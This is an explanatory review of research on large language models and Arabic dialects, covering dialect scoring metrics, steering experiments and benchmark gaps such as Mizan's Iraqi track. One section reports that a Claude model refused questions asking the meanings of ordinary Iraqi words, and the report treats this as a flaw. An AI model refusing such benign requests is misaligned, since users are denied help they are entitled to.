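They then tested nine models available in 2024 on the dialects of eight countries. Native speakers translated instructions such as "write a story beginning with this line" into each dialect, and the team combined them with travel phrases, encyclopedia sentences, tweets and song lyrics. A good answer had to be in the user's dialect. In a second task, the prompt was in English and named the dialect to answer in.

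The score, ADI2, multiplies the outputs of two classifiers. One rates how dialectal a text is, from 0 for pure MSA to 1 for pure dialect, and the other estimates the probability that the text comes from the right country. For example, an answer with a dialectness of 0.8 and a 0.5 probability of being Syrian scores 0.40, or 40%. A pure MSA answer scores 0 whatever the country. Even a native speaker would often score well below 100%, because many sentences are equally normal in Syria and Jordan, so the country classifier splits its probability between the two.

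Almost all scores on dialect prompts were below 50%, and on the hardest dialects no model got above 20%. On the English prompts, only GPT-4o got above 13%, and only for four of the eight dialects. Most failures were answers in Modern Standard Arabic rather than in the wrong dialect, since ADI2 followed the dialectness rating almost exactly (correlations of 0.91 on dialect prompts and 0.99 on English ones).

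The models understood the dialects much better than these scores suggest. Egyptian and Syrian raters found that GPT-4o and Cohere's Command-R+ wrote fluent Arabic and mostly did what the prompt asked, but seldom in the right dialect. The models also translated from dialects into English better than from English into dialects. The scores probably exaggerate this gap because they measure overlap with a reference translation, so a correct dialect translation loses points if its spelling differs from the reference. Such spelling differences are rare in English translations.

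Two further results suggest that the models could write more dialect than they did. Fluency ratings did not fall as the answers became more dialectal. When the team added five example exchanges to the prompt, Command-R+ scored higher on every dialect and type of text tested. Five examples are too few to teach a dialect, so the model must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining.

Robinson and colleagues suspect that post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, pushes models towards MSA because the human-written examples are mostly in MSA. The Command models fit this, since the pretrained versions kept to the user's dialect better than the finished assistants. But post-training doesn't always have this effect. The finished Llama 3.1 was among the best models on dialect prompts, as was its pretrained version. Pretrained models also tend to repeat the prompt,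 which makes their output look more dialectal. The team removed exact copies before computing ADI2, but the raters still saw copying in the output of the pretrained Command-R+.

### Two scores that reward different faults

Research on writing in dialect often uses another score, chrF++, which compares a model's sentence with a human reference. It counts matching sequences of one to six characters, matching words and matching pairs of words. Precision P is the share of the model's sequences that also occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's sequences that the model produced. The score is

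chrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

which gives recall more weight than precision.

chrF gives partial credit to a word with the wrong ending, as in the Italian dialect scores, and it can do the same for an MSA word. The Gulf word for "how much", *bkam*, has three letters in Arabic script, b-k-m, and MSA *kam* has two, k-m. If a model leaves the MSA word in place, its only letter pair, k-m, matches one of the two pairs in the reference, b-k and k-m. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so the MSA word scores 100 × 2.5 / 4.5, or about 56, on letter pairs.

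*AMIYA Shared Task* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. It reports a competition in which six teams trained models to write the dialects of five countries. The baseline, Llama 3.1 8B without further training, had the highest chrF++ for rewriting MSA as Saudi Arabic, at 61.4, but its average ADI2 for Saudi was 0.9%. One reason for the high chrF++ is that part of the Saudi test data is nearly identical to MSA.

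A team from the National University of Singapore first trained a model to translate, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for producing text that a classifier recognised as the right dialect. The table shows the model's scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Moroccan, ADI2 | Moroccan, chrF++ | Saudi, ADI2 | Saudi, chrF++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 32.0 | 32.4 | 0.7 | 60.1 |
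| After | 68.5 | 11.2 | 14.6 | 17.5 |

This result looks very good on ADI2 and very bad on chrF++, and human ratings were closer to chrF++. The team's main entry, a Llama model trained in a similar way, had the highest Moroccan ADI2 in the competition, 70.1%, but a Moroccan rater gave it an average fluency of 1.43 out of 5, the lowest of the four Moroccan entries. Dialect words raise ADI2 even when they don't form a sensible sentence, and using MSA raises chrF++.

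### Rewriting MSA in 25 city dialects

Elshabrawy and colleagues argue that knowing MSA makes models worse at writing in dialect. Without giving examples, they asked four models to rewrite MSA sentences from the MADAR phrasebook in the dialect of a named city, and scored the results with chrF++. For comparison, the models also translated the same sentences into English and French.

| Model | English | French | Average of the dialects |
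| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 14B | 61.7 | 54.9 | 30.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 61.5 | 53.9 | 29.6 |
| Jais 30B | 65.2 | 50.6 | 24.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 44.6 | 31.3 | 11.4 |

Every model did much worse on the dialects, including Jais, the largest of the four and built for Arabic. Part of the gap again comes from the dialects' lack of a standard spelling. The paper also doesn't compare the models with a system that copies the MSA sentence unchanged. Robinson and colleagues made that comparison in AL-QASIDA, and many of the models' translations between MSA and dialects scored below the copied sentence or barely above it.

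The team then mapped the models' internal vectors in two dimensions. The dialects separated in the middle layers of Qwen and Aya, which wrote dialect better, but stayed mixed in Gemma and Jais. This suggests a link between separating dialects internally and writing them well, but the evidence comes from visually inspecting maps of only four models, which also differ in size and training data.

In a numerical test, Elshabrawy and colleagues measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the MSA and dialect versions of a sentence at each layer. In the early and middle layers, smaller distances were associated with better chrF++ scores. They conclude that a dialect has to be close enough to MSA to benefit from it and separate enough to keep its own features. A simpler explanation is that dialects resembling MSA are easier to write, and that chrF++ gives more credit for leftover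 MSA words in those dialects. Under either explanation, the result doesn't support the idea that closeness to MSA does harm.

They also tracked Gemma during fine-tuning on the rewriting task. As training went on, the directions in its vectors that distinguish MSA moved further apart from those that distinguish the dialects, and the scores rose. But anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with a steadily improving score. The plotted angles also stay between about 82 and 90 degrees, so the directions were nearly perpendicular from the start.

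### Penalising the MSA part of a vector

The correlations could not show whether MSA causes the problem, so Elshabrawy and colleagues intervened in training. They trained a probe to distinguish MSA from dialect sentences using Gemma's vectors. They then used singular value decomposition to turn the probe's weights into perpendicular directions, which they call the MSA subspace. The probe has only two labels, so this subspace has at most two dimensions, while Gemma's vectors have more than a thousand.

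Projection measures how much of a vector lies along those directions. In an invented example, the MSA direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the model's vector for a word is (2, 1). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the products gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The projection is 2 times the direction, or (1.2, 1.6), and its length is 2. The rest of the vector, (0.8, −0.6), is perpendicular to the MSA direction.

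During fine-tuning, the team added the length of this projection to the usual loss:

L = L_LM + 0.01 × E[‖H P_MSA‖]

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, H is the model's vectors, P_MSA is the projection matrix, and E is the average over the text. In the example, the penalty is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Training can lower the penalty by moving the vector away from the MSA direction, as long as the prediction loss doesn't rise by more than the penalty falls. Gemma's vectors change during training, so the team retrained the probe every 500 steps. The training data included rewriting from MSA to dialect and from dialect to MSA, so that the model couldn't improve on dialects simply by forgetting MSA.

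The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the penalised version for some of the cities.

| Output | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cairo | 16.92 | 21.81 | +4.89 |
| Amman | 20.41 | 24.59 | +4.18 |
| Riyadh | 23.00 | 26.99 | +3.99 |
| Beirut | 18.49 | 20.24 | +1.75 |
| Rabat | 19.91 | 20.26 | +0.35 |
| Tunis | 17.94 | 17.78 | −0.16 |
| Alexandria | 21.88 | 21.30 | −0.58 |
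| Algiers | 23.64 | 21.67 | −1.97 |
| Average of 25 cities | 20.59 | 22.58 | +1.99 |
| MSA, translated from English | 18.43 | 15.75 | −2.68 |

Four of the 25 cities lost points: Algiers, Fes, Alexandria and Tunis. The five cities in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia lost 0.4 points on average, while the other 20 gained 2.6 points. Elshabrawy and colleagues suggest that dialects such as Tunisian gain little because they were already well separated from MSA. If so, interference from MSA would mostly affect the dialects that resemble it, which also gain most from MSA when a model reads them.

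The experiment shows that the penalty raises chrF++ on most dialects. It is weaker evidence that MSA was the cause, for several reasons.

The team did not try the same penalty on other directions, such as random ones or those that distinguish Cairo from the other cities. Restricting a small model's vectors in any way might reduce overfitting to 2,000 short phrasebook sentences, so the gain might have nothing to do with MSA.

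The paper gives one score per city for each method, without repeated runs. Cairo, which gained the most, had the lowest score of the 25 cities after ordinary fine-tuning. With the penalty it scored 21.81, almost exactly what Alexandria scored without it. People in both cities speak Egyptian Arabic, so part of Cairo's gain is probably a recovery from an unusually bad result.

The team applied the penalty only to the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, deliberately choosing a small model because interference should be strongest in small models. Even with the penalty, Gemma's average of 22.58 was well below the 30.3 that Qwen 3 14B reached without fine-tuning. Nobody knows whether the penalty would help a model that already writes dialect better.

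The formula applies to the model's vectors in general, so the penalty probably also acted while the model was writing MSA. That would explain why translation from English into MSA got worse, a drawback for anyone who needs one model for both varieties.

### Does MSA act as a hub?

Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, looked for signs that models process dialects through MSA. They ran the MADAR sentences in MSA and 25 city dialects through five models: BLOOM, mGPT, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and ArabianGPT, which was trained mainly on Arabic text. Using the vector of every token at every layer, they measured how well the vectors separate the varieties and tested whether one variety attracts the vectors of the others.

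Separation was measured by grouping the vectors into clusters and comparing the clusters with the true varieties. The score, normalized mutual information, is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the varieties and 1 if they match exactly. It averaged about 0.1 for mGPT and 0.2 for BLOOM, much lower than for separate languages in the same models. The varieties therefore overlap heavily, but they don't merge completely, since a linear probe identified the right one of the 26 for 14% to 25% of tokens, compared with 3.8% by guessing. The clusters mixed neighbouring cities most, such as Rabat with Fes and Tunis with Sfax.

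Varieties can overlap without one dominating the others. Suppose a model handles three varieties, and we estimate the probability that each token's vector belongs to each variety. The table below gives invented average probabilities for two such models.

| Tokens from | Overlap: Cairo / Beirut / MSA | Dominance: Cairo / Beirut / MSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cairo | 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.1 / 0.6 |
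| Beirut | 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 |
| MSA | 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 |

In the overlapping model, the varieties are hard to tell apart, but each is mistaken for the others equally often. In the dominated model, Cairo and Beirut tokens look more like Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) than like their own dialect, while MSA tokens still look like MSA. Dominance therefore requires the confusion to run one way, from the dialects toward MSA.

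Sallouh and colleagues computed how much probability each variety attracts from the tokens of the others. If none of the 26 varieties dominated, each would attract about 1/26, or 0.038. The values for all varieties, including MSA, stayed close to that at every layer.

They also compared a token's own variety with each competitor, one at a time:

Λ = p(own variety) / p(competitor)

For example, if a Cairo token has a probability of 0.30 of being from Cairo, 0.35 of being from Alexandria and 0.10 of being MSA, Λ is 0.86 against Alexandria and 3 against MSA. Λ was below 1 in about 30% of all such comparisons, meaning the vector fitted the competitor better. The share was almost the same at every layer, and the team found no consistent pull towards one variety. They conclude that a model's preference for writing MSA does not show that it processes dialects through MSA.

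### What the hub test can miss

Before computing these probabilities, Sallouh and colleagues simplified the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most and drops the rest. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) show in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* that this step can discard the relevant information. They tested a closely related score on 21 models and ten languages. In BLOOM 7.1B, Qwen 3 and SmolLM3, the score suggested strong sharing between languages exactly in the layers where the simplification had kept only two directions. A probe on those two directions identified the language no better than chance, while a probe on the discarded directions was right 96% to 99% of the time.

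Because the simplification could keep too few directions, Sallouh and colleagues kept at least 200 for BLOOM and mGPT. They found no stable dominance with any of the minimums they tried, from 0 to 300, which makes the result fairly robust. But the clusters matched the true varieties better when the researchers kept more directions, so the dropped directions contained information about dialect.

Their evidence that the method can detect a pull at all is weaker. It comes from separate languages, where the share of comparisons below 1 rises sharply in the middle layers, but they required only four or five directions for that test. The rise could be the same artefact that Holmström and colleagues describe, in which case the method has never detected a real hub.

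This matters for the comparison with Elshabrawy's experiment, where the MSA subspace has at most two directions. The probe picks them because they identify MSA, even if the vectors vary little along them. Such a small component could influence which words a model writes while hardly changing probabilities computed from 200 high-variance directions. A similar problem arises in work on separate languages. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) notes that a vector can lie closest to one language's region without decoding into words of that language, so two reasonable tests can give different answers about which language a model uses internally.

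### Steering a model towards dialect

Changing a model's vectors while it writes is a more direct way to find out what stops it from writing dialect. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) did this in two ways with ALLaM 7B and Fanar 9B, two assistants built for Arabic.

In the first, they looked for neurons, single units inside the model, that are often active for one variety and seldom for others. While the model wrote, they amplified the neurons of the target dialect and turned down those of MSA. In the second, they averaged the difference between the model's vectors for dialect sentences and for the MSA versions of the same sentences:

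v = average of (dialect vector − MSA vector)

They then added a multiple of v to the model's vectors at one layer for the first 30 tokens of the answer. The table gives ADI2 as a percentage for prompts written in the dialect. "Asked" means the prompt explicitly requested the dialect.

| Model and dialect | Unchanged | Asked | Neurons | Added vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 30.6 | 63.1 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
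| ALLaM, Moroccan | 16.8 | 51.8 | 30.8 | 31.0 |
| ALLaM, Syrian | 9.4 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| ALLaM, Saudi | 3.6 | 19.4 | 2.7 | 12.4 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 1.8 | 38.3 | 11.9 | 38.4 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 2.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 41.0 |
| Fanar, Syrian | 0.6 | 15.8 | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Fanar, Saudi | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Turning down the MSA neurons brought no consistent improvement and sometimes made the text less fluent. The limited gains came from amplifying the dialect neurons. This counts against a simple version of crowding out, in which a model starts writing dialect once its MSA knowledge is suppressed. The evidence isn't decisive, because the selected neurons covered only 5% to 21% of the direction that separates dialect from MSA, so most of the MSA signal may lie outside the neurons that were turned down.

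The added vector also worked with MSA prompts, where the neuron method failed completely. With the vector, ALLaM reached 21.5% for Egyptian and 29.3% for Moroccan. Both models can clearly write more dialect than they normally do. A plain request worked about as well as the added vector, or better, except for Fanar's Moroccan. The overall result agrees with the AL-QASIDA finding that a few examples in the prompt help.

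Answers with more dialect were not always better. Two speakers of each dialect rated the answers, and for ALLaM, adding the vector raised the average rating in all four dialects. Fanar's average for Moroccan fell from 3.0 to 2.7 out of 5 because the answers became less fluent and less coherent, though an AI judge's scores for the same method and dialect rose from 2.9 to 4.1.

The selected neurons also set MSA apart from the other 25 varieties. The average share of selected neurons that MSA had in common with a dialect was 0.09 in ALLaM and 0.14 in Fanar, compared with 0.40 and 0.55 between two dialects. This does not show that MSA dominates the dialects, but Sallouh's description of MSA as an ordinary member of the group may not hold for assistants built for Arabic.

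### How far the studies conflict, and how to settle it

Elshabrawy and Sallouh agree that the vectors for MSA and the dialects overlap heavily. Elshabrawy and colleagues use "dominance" to mean this overlap and the harm they attribute to it, while Sallouh and colleagues use the word only for a one-way pull. The two teams studied different models. Sallouh and colleagues recorded vectors while models read finished sentences and did not test the models' writing, whereas Elshabrawy and colleagues changed how a model learns to write. Both results can be true, because a model without an MSA hub could still write better dialect after training with the penalty.

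The two explanations conflict on whether MSA is special. If it is one overlapping variety among many, a penalty that pushes the vectors away from the Cairo dialect's directions should help the other dialects about as much as one that pushes them away from MSA's. If MSA crowds out the dialects, only the MSA penalty should help. Repeating Elshabrawy's training with three different penalties would separate these possibilities from a general effect on overfitting. The table shows what each explanation predicts for dialects other than Cairo's.

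| Penalised directions | MSA interferes | Any similar variety interferes | The penalty only limits overfitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSA | gain | gain | gain |
| Cairo | no gain | gain | gain |
| Random | no gain | no gain | gain |

Each version would need to be run several times, since a two-point difference could be noise, and on at least one larger model. The evaluation would need human ratings and ADI2 as well as chrF++, so that leftover MSA doesn't count as success. Computing Sallouh's dominance scores on the same models as they generate text would show whether the penalty helps most where the models give MSA the most probability. Measuring negative interference during pretraining would still require training models from scratch.

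Another test needs no training. The vector that Elozeiri and colleagues added has two parts: the average of all dialects minus MSA, and the target dialect minus that average. Adding only the first part would push a model away from MSA without pushing it towards any particular city's dialect. If the model then wrote good Egyptian to an Egyptian user, MSA would have been the main obstacle. If it wrote a blend of dialects, or nonsense, the model would also need help with Egyptian itself.

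## What one score for a language hides in current large models

The steering and penalty experiments used models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The strongest current assistants are much larger, and developers often summarise their ability in a language with one number. For example, *Jais 3* (2026) reports that adapting six models with up to 375 billion parameters to Arabic raised their average over Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points. Such an average can rise even if the models don't improve in one of the dialects.

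### Two models and three averages

The table gives invented accuracy scores for two models on four dialects, with the number of test questions and speakers for each dialect.

| | A | B | C | D | Plain average | Weighted by questions | Weighted by speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test questions | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 100 | | | |
| Speakers, millions | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 | | | |
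| Model X | 85 | 80 | 75 | 50 | 72.5 | 80.3 | 69.0 |
| Model Y | 74 | 73 | 72 | 68 | 71.8 | 73.1 | 71.2 |

Model X's plain average is (85 + 80 + 75 + 50) / 4 = 72.5. Pooling all the questions raises the average to 80.3, because half of them are in dialect A. Weighting by speakers lowers it to 69.0, because 40% of the speakers use dialect D. Model X scores higher than model Y on the first two averages and lower on the third. Only the separate dialect scores show that Y is 18 points better on dialect D.

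Faisal and colleagues calculated a plain average and a speaker-weighted average for each group of related varieties in their 2024 benchmark. They warned that either can mislead on its own, and therefore also published each group's lowest score and standard deviation.

Their results show how common dialect gaps were in older models. They expressed each gap as a share of the score on the best-resourced variety, so a drop from 80 to 60 counts as 25%. For encoders trained on English labels only, the average loss was 12.5% in topic classification, 15.7% in parsing and 22.3% in named entity recognition. Losses varied widely here too. In topic classification, the Kurdish varieties lost 60.6%, while the Norwegian ones did slightly better than their reference variety.

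### Iraqi Arabic

Several results from 2026 bear on whether larger models have closed these gaps. In *Mizan*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) tested 27 systems on Iraqi Arabic, including GPT-6 Astra three days after its release. Both authors belong to the team working on a national language model for the Iraqi government. Native speakers wrote the 340 questions in Iraqi Arabic or MSA instead of translating an existing test, which avoids foreign subject matter and translators' phrasing. Software could score 190 of them, but the other 150, on writing, translation and safety, still need human judges.

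| Part | MSA questions | Iraqi questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehension, multiple choice | 20 | 50 |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 20 | 50 |
| Finding information in official letters | none | 50 |

Most systems scored 14 to 18 points lower on the Iraqi track than on the MSA track, with gaps ranging from 9.5 to 22.7 points overall. Nine systems answered every MSA question correctly, yet none scored above 84.9 on the Iraqi track. Alseelawi and Aljumaily conclude that every current system has a large dialect gap.

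The scores don't support this conclusion, because the Iraqi track includes a task that the MSA track lacks. In that task, a model extracts six fields, such as the issuing authority and the required action, from official letters according to Iraqi office conventions. No system scored above 56.4 on it. GPT-5's Iraqi score of 84.9 is the average of three tasks, so it averaged at least 99.1 on the other two, which exist in both varieties. On those two tasks, its MSA and Iraqi scores differ by less than one point. Iraqi offices normally write formal Arabic, so the low scores on the letters probably have little to do with dialect.

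Weaker models do seem to have a real gap. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 8B, which came last, scored between 64 and 76 on Iraqi comprehension and knowledge, compared with 80 on MSA.

The study also compares two Arabic models with a general model of similar size. On the Iraqi track, ALLaM 7B scored 64.7 and SILMA 9B 63.2, while Mistral's Ministral 8B scored 73.9. Alseelawi and Aljumaily take this to mean that specialising in Arabic amounts to specialising in MSA, but the two Arabic models also scored lower on MSA, 80 against 90, so the gap between MSA and Iraqi is nearly the same for all three models. The study also ran the Arabic models in a compressed 4-bit form, which can lower accuracy.

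Arabic models give different results on another test, *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025), for which native or near-native speakers translated 3,135 English exam questions into five dialects. The test also includes the same questions in MSA. On the dialects, the Arabic models ALLaM 7B and SILMA 9B averaged 56.0% and 53.1%, compared with 50.1% for the multilingual Aya Expanse 8B and 34.5% for Mistral 7B, an older general model. In such comparisons, the age and quality of the general model seem to matter at least as much as the other model's specialisation in Arabic.

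Alseelawi and Aljumaily call their study a pilot. Each part has 50 questions, so its score could be off by about 10 points. Running all the systems twice changed their overall scores by only half a point on average, but both runs used the same questions, so this doesn't reduce the uncertainty. All the questions are public, so later models may train on them. The test has no human baseline and nothing in the dialect of Mosul.

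### Refusals of ordinary words

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the largest gap in the Mizan table, at 22.7 points. In each of three runs, it refused seven Iraqi questions that asked for the meaning of everyday words, including *hassa* ("now"), *khosh* ("good") and *jahhal* ("children"). Anthropic's interface labelled the refusals as related to harmful cyber content. Answering all seven correctly would have raised the model's Iraqi score from 77.3 to about 82.0, the same as Claude Opus 5's. None of the other 26 systems refused any question.

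Alseelawi and Aljumaily suggest that safety training with too little dialect text makes ordinary dialect words look suspicious. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The model refused 6 of the 50 Iraqi comprehension questions and none of the 20 in MSA. If it refused MSA questions at the same rate, it would still refuse none of the 20 about 8% of the time. A better test would ask the same questions about the MSA equivalents, such as *al-an* for "now".

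A model can also fail in the opposite way by helping with harmful requests. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) sent 500 harmful dialect prompts to seven models and found unsafe answers in 0.2% to 4.6% of cases. These rates are reassuring, but they don't measure unnecessary refusals, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The ranking of the seven models is uncertain because the AI judge agreed with a human on only 77.7% of a sample of 242 answers.

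### Have the gaps narrowed?

The best evidence comes from tests with the same questions in MSA and in dialect. *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on four such tests. The table shows accuracy for two of the models, the Arabic-focused Jais 2 8B and Google's larger Gemma 4 31B.

| Test | Jais 2, MSA | Jais 2, dialect | Gemma 4, MSA | Gemma 4, dialect |
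| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 82.1 | 73.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 |
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 81.2 | 80.0 | 88.8 | 88.1 |
| Exam questions (DialectalArabicMMLU) | 53.2 | 49.4 | 79.0 | 75.5 |
| Banking requests, Palestinian | 20.4 | 16.6 | 75.9 | 71.5 |

Gemma 4 does far better than Jais 2 on dialect in every test. In reading comprehension, its gap between MSA and dialect is 4.9 points, compared with 8.9 for Jais 2. On the other tests, the two models' gaps differ by less than a point. The gap in topic classification is close to zero partly because a few keywords make the task easy. About a tenth of the dialect versions are also identical to the MSA ones, although removing these hardly changed the gap for Jev, a third model in the comparison.

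In the tests by Altakrori and colleagues, the first Jais model, with 13 billion parameters, averaged 47.0% on the five dialects, and Jais 2, with 70 billion, averaged 67.2%. The gap to MSA shrank by only 1.5 points, from 5.0 to 3.5. For someone who asks questions in dialect, the 20-point rise matters much more than the narrower gap.

However, dialect speakers can fall further behind as models improve if the gap is measured as a ratio of error rates. In reading comprehension, Jais 2 gets 17.9% of MSA questions and 26.8% of dialect questions wrong, a ratio of 1.5. Gemma 4 gets 5.6% and 10.4% wrong, a ratio of 1.9.

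The gap can also shrink without any benefit to dialect speakers. Between two versions of Jev, a hosted model that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text, the gap on the exam questions fell from 4.6 to 3.6 points. Accuracy on MSA dropped by almost a point, while accuracy on the dialects barely changed, from 81.10% to 81.12%.

The better models still do worse on some dialects than on others. Gemma 4's reading comprehension gap of 4.9 points is an average of 2.4 for Egyptian, 3.1 for Najdi, 4.4 for North Levantine, 6.3 for Moroccan and 8.1 for Mesopotamian, the variety spoken in Iraq. Jais 2 also had its two largest gaps in Moroccan and Mesopotamian. Gemma 4's 8.1 points is a like-for-like Iraqi gap, about half the 17.6 points in the Mizan table.

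Speech results are just as uneven. In *PolySpeech-100* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.0% on both Najdi and Mesopotamian Arabic, while open models struggled to reach 60% on these dialects. Another system in the benchmark scored 88.1% on Modern Standard Arabic and 33.8% on Moroccan Arabic.

Model size has helped least with local vocabulary. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested whether open models could define words from the German dialect of Mainz. Average accuracy was 4.2%, and the best model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 6.3%. The same models defined English words correctly 86.9% of the time. A comparison with Standard German words would have been more informative, but the use of English probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

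Newer models may be worse at dialects than older ones. *GRDD+* (2025), a paper on Greek dialects, remarks that Claude versions from 4 onwards had lost some dialect ability and gives this as one reason for using Claude 3.7. This is an impression rather than a measured result.

The matched Arabic comparisons all use questions with fixed answers, and they show that strong models now read most dialects nearly as well as MSA on these questions. None of the comparisons includes the largest commercial assistants, and none tests writing, where models still tend to answer in MSA.

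### "Egyptian" is also an average

A score for each country's dialect would still hide differences within the country. Test sets labelled "Egyptian" usually contain the speech of educated people in Cairo. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) examines Sa'idi, the dialect of Upper Egypt and the second most spoken in the country.

Their first experiment tested whether five models assign higher probability to Sa'idi or Cairene Arabic. They took sentences from a Sa'idi collection and changed one feature in each to its Cairene equivalent, such as the prefix that marks the future. As a control, they replaced the same feature with a meaningless form of similar length. This gave 134 sets of sentences, and they compared the average probability per token that each model assigned to each version.

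Four of the models rated the Cairene version most probable in about 80% of cases, even though the rest of each sentence was Sa'idi. Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 50%. When the Cairene version ranked first, the Sa'idi version ranked above the meaningless one about 90% of the time, so the models treat Sa'idi as real Arabic, though less likely than Cairene.

It is less clear that this is a bias against Sa'idi as a whole. In another comparison, using the MADAR phrasebook, the models gave the highest probability to sentences from Aswan, a city in Upper Egypt, more often than to sentences from Cairo. The Aswan translations may be closer to MSA, which most of the models rated highest. As with the AAVE problems, a lower probability doesn't show that a model understands a sentence less well.

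The second experiment tested understanding with multiple-choice exam questions in MSA and Egyptian Arabic. Eida and colleagues replaced grammatical features in the questions and answers with Cairene, Sa'idi or meaningless forms. Changing one feature at a time made little difference, with Sa'idi scores ranging from 1.7 points below the Cairene ones to 0.1 above. The table shows accuracy on one Egyptian test when two or more features changed. Guessing would score 29%.

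| Model | Cairene | Sa'idi | Meaningless forms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jais 2 8B | 57.2 | 53.3 | 48.6 |
| NileChat 4B | 43.6 | 40.0 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2 | 36.4 | 36.5 |

Jais 2's score drops about four points on Sa'idi and almost nine on meaningless forms. Llama's score barely drops on either, but it starts so close to chance that it can't fall much further.

The paper also reports much larger drops. When a Sa'idi feature was added to questions that NileChat had answered correctly in Cairene, it got nearly 35% of them wrong. Most of this drop comes from the model's instability rather than the dialect, since NileChat also got 32% wrong in Cairene of the questions it had answered correctly in Sa'idi. A model that often guesses will lose many correct answers after any change in wording, so the difference between the two directions is a better measure of the dialect's effect.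 Statistical tests that allow for this found the most consistent Cairene advantage in Jais 2, and less consistent ones in the other two models.

The real disadvantage for Sa'idi speakers is probably larger than a few points, because the second experiment left out differences in vocabulary and spelling. But the models in that experiment had at most 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the gap persists in the largest ones.

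### What translated tests miss

Many of these results come from exam questions originally written in English. Technical vocabulary tends to be the same in every variety of Arabic, so translations stay close to MSA. For example, the Saudi version of "Do traits change with age?" in DialectalArabicMMLU is the MSA question without its opening question word. Altakrori and colleagues found that the Saudi and MSA versions of their test shared 70% of their words. An earlier study of travel phrases placed Saudi much further from MSA. A model can therefore do well on a translated Saudi test without knowing much that is specifically Saudi.

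For *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 31 prompts in Saudi dialect, based on expressions that Saudis use. Most were questions about what a phrase means or how to respond to it. One phrase, literally "may God whiten your face", is a warm expression of thanks. Another is an instruction to dash to the shop and back, with a verb form that looks like the word for "blue".

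Human markers gave points for each element of the correct answer and deducted points for mistakes, so scores can fall below zero. A hypothetical answer that earned 12 of 20 points and lost 5 for a made-up origin story would score 7/20, or 35%. Kimi K3 averaged 53.1%, GPT-5.6 52.6%, Gemini 3.7 50.7% and Claude Opus 5 42.7%. Only 11% of the errors were outright inventions. The largest category, at 37%, was misleading framing, such as an explanation in the wrong register or one that distorted the significance of a phrase.

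Claude Opus 5 scored at least 94.8% on the Iraqi comprehension and knowledge questions in Mizan, by the same calculation as for GPT-5. The two tests cover different dialects, but the format probably accounts for much of the difference in scores, because picking the right meaning from four options is easier than explaining a phrase without errors.

The Saudi scores don't show how often models misunderstand Saudi users, because the test is deliberately harder than ordinary conversation. The researchers, who work for the company Perle, tried each prompt on a model beforehand and revised or dropped those it answered perfectly. They did not include comparable idioms in MSA, so the gap between MSA and the dialect is unknown, and they did not measure how well different markers agreed. The test is most useful for its examples of mistakes that an exam question cannot reveal.

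### Testing a model for its users

A developer can avoid most of these problems by reporting a separate score for each dialect, with the number of questions and the margin of error. Fifty questions are too few to detect the gaps that remain in strong models. Belebele has 900 questions per dialect, which was enough for Elsafty and colleagues to place Gemma 4's Egyptian gap between 0.9 and 4.0 points. A test for a large country should include a list of the cities or regions its writers came from.

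Each dialect score should be compared with the score on the same questions in the standard language. It should also be compared with the score of a model trained on the dialect itself, since a low score may only mean that the test is hard. Suppose a large model scores 70 on sentiment classification in Moroccan Arabic. If a small encoder trained on 2,000 labelled Moroccan comments scores 84, the large model is missing something that can be learned from those comments. If the encoder scores 71, the labels or the task may be the problem.

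For recognition tasks such as tagging and sentiment analysis, the amount of dialect text and the dialect's distance from the standard language can guide the choice of which kind of model to try first.

| Situation | Try first | Evidence from Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only a few million words of dialect text exist | A multi-dialect or mixed model | General models beat the Lebanese and Jordanian ones, which had under 4 million tokens |
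| Tens of millions of words, in a distant dialect or another script | A dialect-specific model | DziriBERT had a clear lead on Algerian in Latin letters |
| A billion words or more | Both a dialect-specific and a large multi-dialect model | EgyBERT led MARBERTv2 by only 0.57 points on Egyptian |
| Tagging or names, in a dialect close to the standard | A model pretrained on the standard | The MSA encoder often matched dialect-specific ones |

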